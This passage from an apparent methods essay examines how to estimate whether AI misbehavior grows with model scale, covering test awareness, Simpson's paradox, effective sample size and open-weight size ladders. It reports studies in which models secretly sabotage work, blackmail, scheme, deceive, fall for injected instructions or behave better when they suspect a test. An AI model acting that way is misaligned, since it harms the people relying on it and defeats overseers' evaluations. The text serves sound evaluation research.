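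Suppose a model recognizes the test in a fraction a of runs, and recognition lowers its chance of misbehaving by a fraction s. Then

measured rate = true rate × (1 − a × s)

Suppose a weaker model has a true misbehavior rate of 20% and recognizes 20% of tests, while a stronger one has a true rate of 30% and recognizes 60%. If recognizing a test halves misbehavior, the measured rates are 18% and 21%, so the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 3. If recognition prevents misbehavior entirely, the measured rates are 16% and 12%, and the trend reverses. Li and colleagues point out that a model might also behave worse once it realizes the simulation isn't real, in which case the test exaggerates the increase.

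The summer 2026 study shows how hard it is to tell which of these is happening. In 12 of 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 5 runs, and no model from another company did so in more than 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro also secretly sabotaged the work more often than any other model, which is the opposite of what one would expect if awareness of a test made models behave well.

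Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned a test (58%) and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't (50%). The 95% interval for the difference is about −30 to +45 percentage points, so awareness could have greatly reduced sabotage or greatly increased it. Even with more runs, the difference would be hard to interpret. A model can recognize a test without writing it down, so some of the 8 runs may belong with the 12. Something earlier in a run could also have prompted both the suspicion and the sabotage.

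Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested are more informative. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how much models' own values biased their answers, then repeated the test with a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation. The note reduced the bias in almost all the models. This suggests that they hadn't already treated the prompt as a test, since the note would then have added no information.

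*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting results on whether reasoning about being tested changes a model's behavior. In one set of experiments on open-weight reasoning models, inserting statements about being tested into their reasoning had little effect on their behavior. In others, reasoning about being tested made models refuse more harmful requests or take fewer covert actions. The effect probably depends on the model and the behavior, so researchers can't apply one correction to a whole chart of misbehavior rates.

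Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. The suppression may not have removed all of the model's awareness of being tested, and it could have changed its behavior in other ways. If the figure is roughly right and newer Claude models are similar, awareness explains only a small part of the fall from Claude Opus 4's 96% blackmail rate. But if awareness hides a 7% blackmail rate in one model, that is enough to change the order of two models that both score close to zero.

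## Whether a trend across developers also holds within one developer

Consider an invented example in which four companies have three models each. A researcher knows the size of all twelve, on a scale from 1 to 9, and measures how often each one blackmails:

| Company | Sizes of its models | Blackmail rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 2 and 3 | 10%, 8% and 6% |
| B | 3, 4 and 5 | 30%, 28% and 26% |
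| C | 5, 6 and 7 | 50%, 48% and 46% |
| D | 7, 8 and 9 | 70%, 68% and 66% |

Across the twelve models, the correlation between size and blackmail rate is 0.91, and the fitted line rises by 8.6 percentage points per unit of size. Within every company, however, the rate falls by 2 points per unit. The fitted line slopes upward only because the companies with larger models have higher rates for some other reason. For example, A and B both have a model of size 3, but A's blackmails in 6% of runs and B's in 30%.

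This is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a trend in pooled data disappears or reverses within the groups. A customer could still use the chart to choose among the twelve models, but it would mislead company D about its next model. For a model of size 10, the pooled trend predicts a blackmail rate of 81%, while the trend among D's own models predicts 64%.

The paradox also occurs in real results on language models. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) tested whether a measure of similarity between African languages predicts how well a model applies what it learned in one language to another. When the task was finding names in text, the correlation was −0.18 across 396 results pooled from three models, but +0.60, +0.37 and +0.51 within the individual models. The model with the highest average similarity also had the lowest average task score, which helped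 reverse the pooled trend.

### Separating the two trends

A regression can estimate both trends at once if it includes each developer's average scale and a term for the developer:

y_ij = a + b_W(x_ij − x̄_j) + b_B x̄_j + u_j + e_ij

Here y_ij is the misbehavior rate of model i from developer j (or its log-odds, which suit real rates better). The model's scale is x_ij, for example the logarithm of its parameter count, and x̄_j is the average scale of developer j's models. The slope b_W is the within-developer trend, and b_B is the between-developer trend. The developer effect u_j is how far developer j's models lie above or below the line for reasons other than scale. The intercept is a, and e_ij is the remaining error, including run-to-run noise.

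In the invented example, b_W is −2 and b_B is +10. A regression on size alone averages the two, weighting each by its share of the variation in size. Differences between companies make up 88% of that variation, so the result is 0.88 × 10 + 0.12 × (−2), or about 8.6.

The within-developer slope estimates the effect of scale better, because anything a developer does to all its models cancels out. The between-developer slope also reflects every other difference between the companies. With only four company averages, a correlation has to reach 0.95 to be significant.

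Pooling can hide a real trend as well as create a false one. *TrustMI* (2026), a study of how far AI assistants trust their users, measured how often attacks with injected instructions succeeded against six open-weight models:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Slope in log-odds per tenfold size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5 | 14.3% (9 billion parameters) | 33.6% (27 billion) | 2.3 |
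| Llama 3.1 | 2.2% (8 billion) | 6.0% (70 billion) | 1.1 |
| OLMo 3 and 3.1 | 0.9% (7 billion) | 11.4% (32 billion) | 4.0 |

The larger model was more vulnerable in every family, and the confidence intervals within each pair don't overlap. But across all six models, the Spearman correlation between size and vulnerability is only 0.49, partly because the largest model belongs to a resistant family, and it is far from significant. The slopes also differ almost fourfold between families, so a single value of b_W would describe none of them well. These results concern falling for an attack rather than misbehaving unprompted, but the statistical problem is the same.

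### What twelve related models are worth

Models from one developer tend to share data, methods and safety training, so a second model from the same company adds less information than a model from a new one. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent models that would carry as much information as the related models in the study. To find it for a slope, divide the number of models by approximately

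1 + (m − 1)ρ_x ρ_u

where m is the number of models per developer. ρ_x measures how alike one developer's models are in scale, and ρ_u how alike they are in the part of misbehavior that scale doesn't explain. For each, 1 means identical and 0 means no more alike than models from different developers.

If each developer has three models, and we assume that ρ_x is 0.6 and ρ_u is 0.8, the divisor is 1 + 2 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 1.96, so twelve models count as about six. For a measured correlation of 0.6, the 95% interval would be roughly −0.41 to 0.95, compared with 0.04 to 0.87 if all twelve models counted fully. If we instead assume that ρ_x is 0.3 and ρ_u is 0.5, twelve models would count as about nine.

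The formula multiplies the two similarities because shared habits distort the slope only if a developer's models also cluster in scale. If every developer had models at the same three sizes, a careless company would raise measured misbehavior equally at all three, leaving the slope unchanged. Then ρ_x is −0.5 and the divisor is 0.2, so twelve models are as informative as 60 unrelated ones, provided that scale has the same effect at every company. Researchers who can choose which models to test should therefore look for developers whose models overlap in size.

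Repeated prompts create the same problem. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of sycophancy in three generations of Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to only 350 prompts. Responses to the same prompt were correlated (ρ = 0.171), so the 8,830 carried about as much information as 1,716 independent ones. The study's original intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow, although its main findings held up in a corrected test.

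### Four ways to allow for developers

*Developer fixed effects* give each developer its own intercept, so the regression uses only comparisons between models from the same developer. A developer with only one model contributes nothing to the estimated trend. In the sabotage experiment by Lynch and colleagues, using fixed effects would remove Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 and Grok 4.3, and five of the remaining nine models would be Claude.

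Fixed effects also make errors in estimated size more damaging. In the earlier example of frontier models with threefold intervals on their sizes, the estimated slope was 52% of the true slope. If ρ_x is 0.6, only 40% of the variation in size is within developers, and the estimated slope would be about 30% of the true slope. However, an error that affects all of a developer's models equally, such as one caused by a shared tendency to refuse factual questions, cancels out.

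*Partial pooling*, with models grouped by developer, can also include developers that have only one model. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of multilingual knowledge, groups models by family and gives each family its own intercept and its own slope on the logarithm of parameter count. Without these terms, the analysis would treat results from the same family as independent, and the confidence intervals would be too narrow.

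Data from only a few developers give little information about how much developers differ in general. With four developers, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of the developer effects runs from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate, even if every developer's average is known exactly. How strongly to pool across developers is therefore mostly an assumption. Standard corrections for clustered data don't solve this, because they work best with about 50 groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, notes that with 11 to 20 groups, tests with an intended false positive rate of 5% have an actual rate of 8% to 12%. Most comparisons of misbehavior include fewer than ten developers.

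*Leaving one developer out* means refitting the trend with each developer removed in turn. This shows whether one company produces the whole result, but not whether all of them share a confounder. In the invented example, the pooled slope stays between 7.6 and 8.8 whichever company the researcher drops, so the trend looks stable even though it is completely misleading.

*Shuffling whole developers* tests whether chance could have produced the trend. The researcher keeps each company's three rates together and reassigns them to another company's model sizes. Four companies can be ordered in only 24 ways. In the example, the real order gives the strongest possible rise and the reverse order gives an equally extreme fall, so the p-value is 2/24, or 8.3%. Even this perfect pattern falls below the usual 5% threshold only if the researcher predicted a rise in advance, because then the fall doesn't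 count and the p-value is 1/24, or 4.2%.

Shuffling the rates *within* each company tests the trend within companies. Three models have six possible orders, so four companies have 6⁴ = 1,296. If rates fall with size at all four companies, the two-sided p-value is 0.15%. The twelve models are therefore much better evidence of the small decline within companies than of the steep rise between them. With real models and 100 runs of each, though, run-to-run noise would hide differences of 2 points.

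All of these methods can still hide differences in trend between developers. An average within-developer slope means little if blackmail rates rise from one generation to the next at DeepSeek and fall at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Size, release date and post-training

Comparing models from one developer doesn't control for what that developer changes over time, which was the weakness of Apollo Research's comparison of generations. If a company releases three models, each larger than the last and each with revised post-training, no statistical method can separate the effect of size from the effect of post-training. A regression with an intercept, a slope for scale and a slope for release date has three unknowns, so it fits the results from three models perfectly, whatever caused them.

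More models help only if scale and release date don't rise together. Adding release date to the regression multiplies the variance of the scale slope by 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between scale and date. If r is 0.95, the variance grows about tenfold, so 30 models give about as much precision as three would if scale and date were uncorrelated. The effect of post-training is even harder to separate from that of scale, because each release may have its own version of post-training, and a separate term for every version would leave no data to estimate the scale slope.

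In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) faced this problem with a much larger set of models. Parikh asked 105 models to name one thing from each of 96 categories, such as trees, and scored how unusual each model's answers were. Unusual answers aren't misbehavior, but the analysis is a good example of a within-developer test. Among 58 models from six major developers, later releases tended to give more conventional answers. The correlation between release order and unusualness was −0.27, and shuffling the release order within each developer produced a correlation this strong only 4.2% of the time.

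But developers don't release the same kind of model every time. When Parikh compared small models only with small models and flagships only with flagships, the correlation weakened to −0.12 and the p-value rose to 0.42. Leaving out Claude brought the correlation back to −0.40, with a p-value of 0.014, but Parikh chose that exclusion after seeing the data. Parikh also notes that size, release date and the amount of post-training vary together in the sample, and 105 models were too few to separate their effects.

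Comparing models of the same generation at different product tiers reduces the influence of release date. Xu and colleagues' deception study tested one such pair from each of three developers on three kinds of task. With ordinary instructions, the higher-tier model deceived less in seven of the nine comparisons. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol deceived in 2% of coding tasks, and the lower-tier Terra in 11%. With an inducement to deceive, the higher-tier model deceived less in five of the nine, about what chance would produce.

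A model's tier is an imperfect substitute for its size. Of these three developers, only DeepSeek publishes parameter counts. A company may also train its cheaper model on its larger model's answers, or test the cheaper model less for safety, so the two can differ in more than size.

### A disputed trend in evaluation awareness

One dispute shows how much a scale trend can depend on which developers' models a study includes. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, tested whether larger models more clearly represent that a prompt comes from a test. They used a *linear probe*, a direction in each model's internal activity that separates test prompts from prompts in ordinary use. They derived the direction from 203 contrasting examples and checked it on 400 other prompts.

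The score works like the one in *EvalDetectBench*, so random guessing scores 0.5. In models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, the best probe's distance from 0.5 grew with size along a power law, so each tenfold increase in size multiplies the distance by the same factor. Chaudhary and colleagues concluded that size matters more than model family and that the power law could help forecast deceptive behavior in larger models.

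The paper counts 15 models from four families but names only ten: five Gemma 3 models, two Llama 3.1 models, two Phi-3 models and one GPT-OSS model. Only Gemma 3 has more than two sizes, and its largest model departed from the pattern. The paper excludes Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, citing unusual results and reports that Qwen models had seen some benchmarks during training. An appendix shows that Qwen's scores didn't rise with size.

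In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) repeated the test on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5, and also asked each model directly whether the prompts came from a test.

| Family | Billions of parameters | Probe score | Correct when asked directly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.71, 0.79, 0.79, 0.69, 0.75, 0.73 | 56%, 49%, 48%, 59%, 62%, 59% |
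| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 0.76, 0.66, 0.59 | 77%, 61%, 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 | 0.87, 0.69 | 51%, 52% |

Qwen shows no steady rise on the probe, and Gemma 2 declines. With 400 prompts, chance can move each score by about 0.05 in either direction, which could explain some of the variation in Qwen but not Gemma's fall of 0.17. The pattern also depends on the measure, since the three larger Qwen models did better than the three smaller ones when asked directly, but not on the probe.

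Manek's results don't refute a rise in the families that Chaudhary and colleagues tested, because the two studies used partly different families. A decline in Gemma 2 is compatible with a rise in Gemma 3, and Manek tested Llama 3.2 instead of Llama 3.1. Qwen 2.5 is the only family in both papers, and neither found a steady rise in it, so much of the dispute is about whether to include Qwen when judging the trend.

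Manek tested the argument for excluding Qwen, which was that it had memorized the test questions. Given the first 60% of a question, none of the models could reproduce much of the rest, and Qwen did no better than the others. The questions were also less predictable than similar text for all 11 models, whereas memorization would have made them more predictable. Qwen may still have learned from general writing about AI evaluations. But unusual results are a poor reason to exclude a family from a test of whether a law holds across families.

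A third study, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), found a weak trend when 37 open-weight models from seven families classified transcripts as tests or real use. On the same kind of scale, scores rose by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size. Instruction tuning raised scores by 0.05 to 0.17 within a family, so for some models it had a larger effect than an increase from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The 0.07 figure pools all seven families, so it could combine differences between developers with the effect of size.

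All three studies may partly measure sensitivity to prompt format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) points out that standard probes learn to distinguish benchmark questions from chat messages, so a probe can succeed by detecting multiple-choice formatting. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts that vary format and purpose separately, the best model scored only 0.62, and the tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 fell from 0.68 to 0.51.

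Together, the studies are compatible with evaluation awareness increasing slightly with scale on average, though not in some model families. They don't support using a power law to forecast a frontier model's evaluation awareness.

### Size ladders with open weights

A size ladder largely avoids the release-date problem, because the developer builds all the models at about the same time. *SchemeArena* tested a short ladder, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, in about 400 scenarios designed to provoke scheming. When the prompt gave the models a long-term goal, the smaller model schemed in 81.2% of runs and the larger one in 79.1%. When the prompt also hinted at how to pursue the goal, the rates were 99.5% and 98.9%, too close to 100% to show a trend.

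For the prompt without hints, the 95% interval for the difference in scheming rates runs from about 8 points lower for the larger model to 3 points higher. That excludes the slope of 0.7 from earlier examples, under which the larger model would have schemed in about 87% of runs. The team kept only scenarios in which at least one of four models schemed, and those four included Qwen3-32B but not Qwen3-8B. This should have inflated the larger model's rate, yet the rate was no higher, which strengthens the result. Still, the comparison covers only two models from one company, in scenarios meant to provoke scheming.

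Huang and colleagues' loss-of-control study, in which risk scores and failure rates had a correlation of 0.84, covers Qwen models from 14 to 397 billion parameters. They report that larger scale tends to raise the risk score, but that the most capable models no longer rank by capability. The Qwen models aren't a clean ladder, however. The smallest belongs to an older generation, and three of the other four use only a fraction of their parameters on each token:

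| Model | Total parameters | Active on each token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 14 billion |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 10 billion |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 17 billion |

The Spearman correlation between the total-size and active-size columns is −0.1, so a trend with total size would not be evidence of a trend with active size. Only the last three models form a proper series of sizes. Huang and colleagues ran each of those three with and without extended reasoning, and reasoning raised the score for misaligned motives by 18% to 33%. A researcher who compared a small model without reasoning to a large one with it could easily mistake this increase for an effect of size.

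Other studies suggest that model family often matters more than size. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), doubling the size of a Qwen model changed one measure by about 1.4 percentage points, while switching to another family changed it by about 19. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), when a user pushed back on an answer, simple disagreement unsettled Qwen models more than emotional appeals did, and the reverse held for Llama models, with one exception among eight models of different sizes.

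Size can also change the kind of misbehavior without changing the total. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) compared Qwen models with 32 and 235 billion parameters, as well as a reasoning version. The overall rate of violations didn't fall, but the mix of covert and open violations shifted, so a test that counted only one kind would have shown a trend.

Sometimes a comparison within one family supports the pooled trend. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned 13 models on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. Larger models deteriorated more, with a correlation of 0.67. This is weaker evidence than the correlation suggests, because the correlation comes mainly from models above 200 billion parameters. Two of the three models that deteriorated most are versions of the same DeepSeek model, and the third is GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI hasn't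 disclosed. But the paper also cites an experiment with medical data, after which Qwen3-32B was misaligned in about 42% of answers and Qwen3-8B in at most 9%. Because the Qwen3 result matches the pooled trend, it is less likely that differences between developers created that trend.

### Checkpoints at two sizes

Comparing checkpoints of one model, as Apollo Research did with Claude Opus 4, isolates the effect of later training but reveals nothing about size. Checkpoints from a size ladder can show both. The open-weight Olmo 3 models come in two sizes, and their developer released a copy of each after every stage of training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports how often these copies gave any sign in their answers that they suspected a test, over 3,000 answers each:

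| Training stage | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining only | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After learning from example answers | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After training on preferences | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| After reasoning training | 3.2% | 6.1% |

Training on example answers raised the rate of signs of suspicion several-fold at both sizes and left no clear difference between them. After reasoning training, the larger model showed these signs almost twice as often as the smaller one. The earlier stages suggest that most of this gap comes from how the two sizes responded to later training, although comparing only the finished models would suggest a scale trend. The finished Qwen3 models in the same study had nearly equal rates, 5.4% for 8 billion parameters and 5.3% for 32 billion. Most of the signs were weak or ambiguous, so the rates are weak evidence about deliberate deception.

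This design can test whether larger models respond more strongly to post-training, which a plain ladder can't. If they do, the effect of size depends on the post-training, so a single number can't describe it.

### Whether ladders represent frontier models

Critics can argue that the models in open-weight ladders are too small. Manek's models stop at 32 billion parameters, and closed frontier models may have trillions. Misbehavior could appear only above some threshold. In the experiments with insecure code, the smallest models hardly deteriorated, and an earlier study of models from 1 to 32 billion parameters found no significant trend with size. A researcher with only those models could have concluded that size doesn't matter.

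Frontier models also probably receive more reinforcement learning and more safety training than most models in research ladders. Smaller open-weight models may be trained partly on the outputs of larger ones, which would make the models in a ladder behave more alike than models trained separately.

The argument about size is weaker now that outsiders can compare two large models from one generation, DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, which have 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. Open model families also let outsiders test whether a trend fitted to the smaller models predicts the behavior of the largest, which closed models don't allow. The result is discouraging in Ren and colleagues' lying test, where a line through Llama 3.1's 8- and 70-billion-parameter models predicts that the 405-billion-parameter model would lie in about 62% of scenarios, but it lied in 28%.

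An open-weight ladder is therefore good evidence about whether size changes behavior under one recipe and within one range of sizes, but poor evidence about a model several times larger from a different company. Extrapolation would be more reasonable if ladders from many developers showed the same trend, but so far the results differ even in direction. Larger models were more vulnerable to attack in all three *TrustMI* families, schemed no more than smaller ones in *SchemeArena*, and behaved better among the Qwen3 models that Petrova and Burden tested.

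### Publishing trends against relative size

Only the developers can build ladders that reach the largest closed models. They could publish the results without revealing any parameter counts, because the slope depends only on ratios between sizes. If N₁ is the smallest model's parameter count, then for any other model of size N

log₁₀(N) = log₁₀(N₁) + log₁₀(N/N₁)

The unknown log₁₀(N₁) is the same for every model in the ladder, so it changes the intercept but not the slope. If a company reported misbehavior rates of 20%, 33% and 50% for models at 1, 10 and 100 times an undisclosed size, with 500 runs of each, the slope would be about 0.7 in log-odds per tenfold increase in size, with a margin of error of roughly 0.14 from run-to-run noise. That margin excludes chance differences between training runs, which the company could measure by training one of the smaller models twice.

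The compute needed to train smaller versions of a flagship model depends on their sizes. Versions at 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4 of its size would together need about a third of its training compute if they all trained on the same text as the flagship, or about 7% if the amount of text shrank in proportion to size. If the text shrinks too, parameter count and training length change together, so their effects can't be separated. The small models would also need the flagship's post-training, including its safety training, because otherwise the company would be measuring the effect of leaving it out.

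Outsiders would have to trust the company's ratios and its choice of tests. Naming the tests in advance would stop the company from publishing only the most reassuring slopes. An auditor with access to the parameter counts could confirm the ratios without revealing the counts. The EU's AI Office can already request those counts for models on the European market, but it would also need the company to build the smaller models and run the same tests on them.
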